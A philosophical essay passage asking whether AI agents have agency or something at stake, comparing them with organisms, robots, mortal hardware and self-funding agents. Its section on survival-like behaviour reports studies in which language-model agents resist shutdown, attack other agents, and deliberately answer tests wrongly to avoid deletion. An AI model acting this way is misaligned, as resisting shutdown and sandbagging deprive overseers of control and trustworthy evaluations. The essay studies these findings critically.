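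- Individuality: it produces or at least sustains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: what it needs in order to sustain itself determines what is good or bad for it.
- Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A patient may benefit from a nurse's care, but the patient is not the source of that care.

They conclude that language models fail the first two and partly fail the third. People and their tools keep the model in existence, and running it does not change its weights. Its standards come from training, in which engineers adjust the weights to reduce a measure of error they chose.

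Barandiaran and Almendros also write that a model never notices its mistakes unless someone prompts it. This claim is out of date, because models that reason step by step often catch their own errors. Their main point about norms is unaffected, because it concerns where the standard of correctness comes from.

On the third condition, they describe a language model as reactive, since it produces nothing until it receives a prompt. They accept that AI agents are a partial exception, because what an agent writes becomes part of its next input. They compare a language model to Leonard Shelby in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. This comparison arguably supports the opposing view, because Shelby is clearly an agent, so a lack of memory can't be what stops a language model from being one.

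A more interesting reply starts from their own view that human agency rests on habits as well as metabolism, because a network of habits can sustain itself and produce its own norms. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher writes philosophy, which strengthens the habits that make her one.

An AI agent could develop something similar. Suppose its notes describe it as careful with sources. It reads this, checks its sources, records that it did so, and reads the record the next time. The habit then helps to maintain itself. Unlike a person's habit, however, the note does not weaken when it goes unused. A memory system that erased unused notes would reduce this difference, although the agent would not need to maintain the rule that erased them.

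Others would reject the three conditions. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that if the mind consists in drawing conclusions from representations of the world, it is hard to deny agency to AI systems. A language model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella does this. The philosopher Luciano Floridi describes such systems as "agency without intelligence". Barandiaran and Almendros object that not every output is an action. If the wind pushes someone towards a bicycle, for example, that person has not reached for it. The example shows that we need to distinguish actions from other events, but a coding agent following its own plan is not much like a person being pushed by the wind.

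### Can a computer find anything relevant?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm works in a "small world", where its rules have already defined every problem. A chess program, for example, never has to work out that the colour of the table is irrelevant. An organism, they argue, lives in a "large world", where it has to pick out what matters from an indefinite number of features before it can reason about any of them.

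They give two reasons why computers cannot "realise relevance". First, no algorithm can fully capture the process. Second, nothing is good or bad for an algorithm, so nothing can be relevant to it. They argue that real motivation can come only from precariousness.

Language models handle vague requests fairly well. If someone asks for help with a party for a child who has a nut allergy, a model will usually mention that the cake might contain nuts, without being told what to consider. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that the people who wrote the training text had already worked out what matters at parties. The ability probably does come from that text, but people also learn much of this from others.

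The claim about algorithms does not rule out agency in hurricanes. Jaeger and colleagues deny that physical processes in general are computations, and a weather model only approximates a storm. If being impossible to capture fully in an algorithm were enough for agency, a storm might qualify. Jaeger and colleagues therefore have to rely mainly on their second reason, which excludes computers because they are not precarious, and storms because, although precarious, they cannot anticipate what their behaviour will lead to.

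### Simulation and instantiation

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, makes a different argument, which concerns consciousness. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A computer's physical states are voltages, which vary continuously.
2. They count as symbols only because someone treats one range of voltages as 1 and another as 0.
3. This person, the "mapmaker", must already have experiences, because concepts come from experience.
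4. Computation therefore presupposes experience and cannot produce it.

Lerchner illustrates the second step with a device that goes through a fixed sequence of voltages. Depending on how we assign meanings to the voltages, the sequence could represent a melody, the same melody backwards, or a series of share prices. Nothing in the voltages makes any one of these readings correct.

He concludes that a computer can simulate a conscious process but cannot physically reproduce it, just as a simulation of digestion does not break down food. Giving the computer a robot body would not change this, just as connecting a weather model to live sensors does not turn it into the atmosphere.

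A functionalist can adapt Chalmers's reply to Putnam's argument about storms. Relabelling a device's voltages does not change its causal organisation, so if a mind depends on that organisation, it does not need anyone to assign meanings to the voltages.

Lerchner answers that all the causes are in the silicon, so a conscious chip would have to be conscious because of its material, whatever program it ran. This does not follow, because two programs send different patterns of current through the same transistors, just as the same water can flow smoothly or form a whirlpool. Someone could hold that only some of these patterns give rise to experience without appealing to symbols.

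Lerchner also allows that an artificial system, even a non-biological one, might be conscious because of its physical constitution. We would still have to find out which physical processes matter. He mentions self-production and energy regulation as processes that other researchers have linked to experience, so his argument leads back to conditions like those in the table.

### Does it matter that people maintain AI?

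A defender of AI could say that its dependence on electricity and human upkeep differs only in degree from that of living things. Human adults cannot make nine of the twenty amino acids in their proteins and have to get them from food. Newborn babies need other people for nearly everything. According to *A Matter of Time*, having an internal purpose is not enough to separate every organism from every possible machine.

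It seems more useful to ask what a system does with what it receives. A baby uses the amino acids in milk to build proteins, some of which digest more milk. Electricity passes through a chip and leaves as heat without repairing anything. A language model therefore currently differs greatly from a baby, even though both need outside help.

The difference could shrink gradually. AI agents might order spare parts for a data centre, then direct robots to fit them, and eventually run the chip factories, power stations and mines. The machinery would make and maintain its own constraints without any staff. But the self-producing system would be the whole industry, and a single language model would be one part of it, as an enzyme is part of a cell.

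We could credit today's data centres only with the regulation that would continue if the people left. Hot chips would still slow down, and backup generators would still start in a power cut, but nobody would replace failed drives or refuel the generators. Most of a data centre's adaptivity belongs to its staff, so that adaptivity gives us little reason to attribute a further mind to the building. The same rule would attribute a government's response to rising carbon dioxide to people, not to the planet.

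### Survival-like behaviour in AI agents

Some language-model agents act as if their own survival mattered to them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put agents on a simulated grid where every step used energy and agents died when they ran out. The instructions included these rules but did not tell the agents to survive.

In one test, two agents started side by side with little energy and no food in sight. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials, and two Gemini models did so in 50%. The other five models never attacked. When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game, its attack rate fell to 17%. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only six trials per condition. If so, attacks fell from five to one, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance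 about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure from beyond an area of deadly poison. GPT-4o followed the instruction in only 33% of trials, compared with 100% when the path was safe. Three larger models always went into the poison but got only about half as far as on the safe path, so staying out may have been a reasonable response to a task that looked impossible.

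Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models learn this behaviour from human writing, which is full of reasoning about survival. If so, models do not always learn it. Fortune (2026) reports that one simulated society of GPT-5-mini agents lasted only seven days because the agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival".

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in 142 scenarios. In each, a simulated person left the agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. The agents showed self-preservation in 26.4% of 6,944 trials, with rates from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper defines self-preservation by behaviour and makes no claim about intent.

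Some of their comparisons suggest that consequences for the agent itself affect its behavior. Agents blocked the intended outcome in 24% of trials when they faced permanent deletion, and in 12% when they faced restriction instead. Agents deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of trials when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5% when the score had no such consequence.

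Other comparisons suggest that agents resist because of the task or the people affected. A coding agent told to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of trials, but it resisted in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Agents resisted a budget cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool as when it would remove the agent.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to isolate self-interest by giving a model the same decision twice, first as a system that is about to be replaced and then as its replacement. The test is meant to detect models that recommend keeping the old system in the first role but switching to the new one in the second. However, a model might reverse its recommendation simply because it argues for whichever side it has been given.

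Experiments on shutdown have also produced conflicting results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

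Three models stopped resisting shutdown when a team at Google DeepMind explained to them how to let it happen. They also stopped when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. We would expect the opposite if they feared replacement.

*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) explains such behaviour without assuming a survival instinct. An agent with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, so it may avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two earlier studies and considers self-preservation in current models only "weakly plausible". Role-play could also explain the results, and some of the scenarios left agents with no harmless way to keep their goals.

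Even if an AI consistently tried to survive, that would not show that it had anything at stake. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, another language model simulated the results of every tool call, so an agent that resisted "permanent deletion" was never in danger of it. Conversely, an oak tree's life is at stake when someone fells it, even though the tree does nothing to stop them. To find out whether an AI has something at stake, we have to look at what its existence depends on as well as how it behaves.

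### Robots with needs

In the late 1940s, the neurophysiologist William Grey Walter built small wheeled robots that returned to their hutch to recharge when their batteries ran low. Many robot vacuum cleaners now do the same. Both detect a trend and act before it reaches a limit, as Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires. But reaching that limit does not end the robot's existence, because a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery works again once someone charges it.

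In 2009 Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke argued that to avoid this objection, an artificial agent would have to generate its own identity as a system and regulate its interactions with its surroundings according to what it needs to remain viable. A robot vacuum cleaner does not generate its own identity, and it only imitates this kind of regulation, because its owner decides what counts as viable.

Di Paolo took a step towards such an agent in simulations that he published in 2000 and discussed further in 2003. He evolved robots that approached lights and also kept the activity of their artificial neurons within a set range. If a neuron's activity left the range, its connections changed until it returned. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right sensors. At first the robots moved away from the lights, but many eventually adjusted and approached the lights again, although they had not evolved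 to handle the swap.

The robots changed their own parameters in response to a disturbance, which a flame does not do. But they only imitated having something at stake, because a neuron would have come to no harm if its activity had stayed outside the range. Di Paolo suggested that robots might instead conserve habits, which could give them norms without a metabolism. As with an AI agent's notes, this would depend on whether the habits needed the robot's activity in order to persist.

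In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed a more vulnerable kind of robot, built from soft materials with sensors throughout so that it could detect damage to its body and act to prevent it. They hoped such a machine might develop something like feelings.

This robot could have real adaptivity, because the damage it avoided would be damage to itself. But it would be fragile, not precarious, because a soft robot stays intact when switched off. To be precarious, it would need a body that fell apart unless the robot kept repairing it. To be self-producing, it would also have to make the materials for the repairs.

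### Hardware that dies with its knowledge

Ordinary computers keep software separate from hardware, so anyone can copy a model's weights to a new machine when the old one breaks. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called this a kind of immortality and proposed giving it up to save energy. In his "mortal computation", a network would learn to use the quirks of one piece of analogue hardware. Its weights would be useless on any other piece, so what it had learned would be lost when the hardware failed.

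Mortal hardware would be an individual in one sense that stored weights are not, because nobody could copy it exactly. It would also have something to lose. But if its memory kept its state without power, it would only imitate precariousness, because the network could stand idle for years without forgetting anything and would end through wear, not inactivity. A mature network could also teach a new one by example, though not copy itself exactly.

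In 2023, Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston connected the idea with Friston's free energy principle and argued that a mortal computer should also work to preserve the body that its knowledge depends on. Such a machine could be adaptive with respect to its own existence, since it would lose everything it had learned if it lost its body. But unless it also made its own components, it would still depend on a factory for that body.

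### Agents that pay for their own computing

Charging an agent for computing is an easier way to make its existence depend on its activity. Most agents use models that run on someone else's computers and cost money with each use. *ClawCoin* (2026), which proposes a currency for AI agents, describes an agent without a paid-up budget as "for practical purposes offline".

Zhang and Shang (2026), in *AI Agent Economics*, set up simulated worlds with six agents each. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, lost 3 a day plus 0.08 each time it used its language model, and had to stop when it reached zero. In the main experiment, agents used the model about 23 times a day, so an agent that earned nothing would have lasted roughly eight days. Agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity problems, and they could give or lend it to one another.

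Zhang and Shang then tested whether the agents were responding to words or to consequences. When they removed the instruction to survive but kept the consequences, agents helped others that were running low on energy about as often as before. When they kept the energy balances but removed their consequences, transfers fell from 41 to 1 across four worlds, and agents completely stopped helping others that were running low.

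This is better evidence of something at stake than a fictional threat of deletion, because the agents actually stopped when their energy ran out. An agent's knowledge of its balance could also count as semantic information, if we define its existence as continuing to run. But running out of energy only ended the agent's participation in the experiment. Its weights remained on a server, and a researcher could have restarted it by changing one number.

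*OpenLife* (2026) applies the idea outside simulations by giving six agents lasting memories, internet access and a budget that serves as their "metabolism". After about twelve weeks, the project reported that the agents had become distinct from one another and earned their first outside income, but it does not claim to have created life.

An AI agent that earned its whole budget would meet one condition that a candle flame also meets, because its activity would help bring in the energy it runs on. It would also adapt, by detecting that money was running short and looking for work. But it would only imitate metabolism, because the money would pay for electricity and would not rebuild the agent. An agent that ran out of money would stop running but, like a dormant seed and unlike a dead animal, it could start again.

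A programmer could raise the stakes by deleting a bankrupt agent's weights and memory, which would give the agent a permanent loss to avoid. Enactivists would probably still not call it precarious, since its files don't need its activity to hold together and would disappear only because someone chose to delete them. This reply excludes the agent, but it relies heavily on how something ends. A laboratory animal also has plenty at stake if a researcher will kill it for failing a test, even though its body would otherwise have survived.

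### Chemical artificial life

Chemists could avoid most of these problems by building a system that makes its own parts. Its self-production would be real even though people had designed it, because what matters is how the system maintains itself now. Swimming oil droplets do not maintain themselves this way, since a droplet survives when its reactions stop.

According to *A Matter of Time*, nobody can yet build a fully autonomous cell from scratch. The nearest success so far started from an existing organism. In 2016, researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute made a genome with only 473 genes and used it to replace the genome of a bacterial cell. The cell grew and divided, and its descendants built all their proteins from the new genome. These cells are precarious, individuated and self-producing, like other bacteria. They are probably less adaptive, because the researchers removed every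 gene that the cells could do without in a rich, stable broth.

If someone did build such a cell, it would meet conditions that the most capable AI agents fail, but it could not hold a conversation or plan a meal. Someone who thinks minds depend on self-maintenance would have to rank the cell above the agents, at least as a possible subject with interests of its own, while a functionalist would rank the agents higher.
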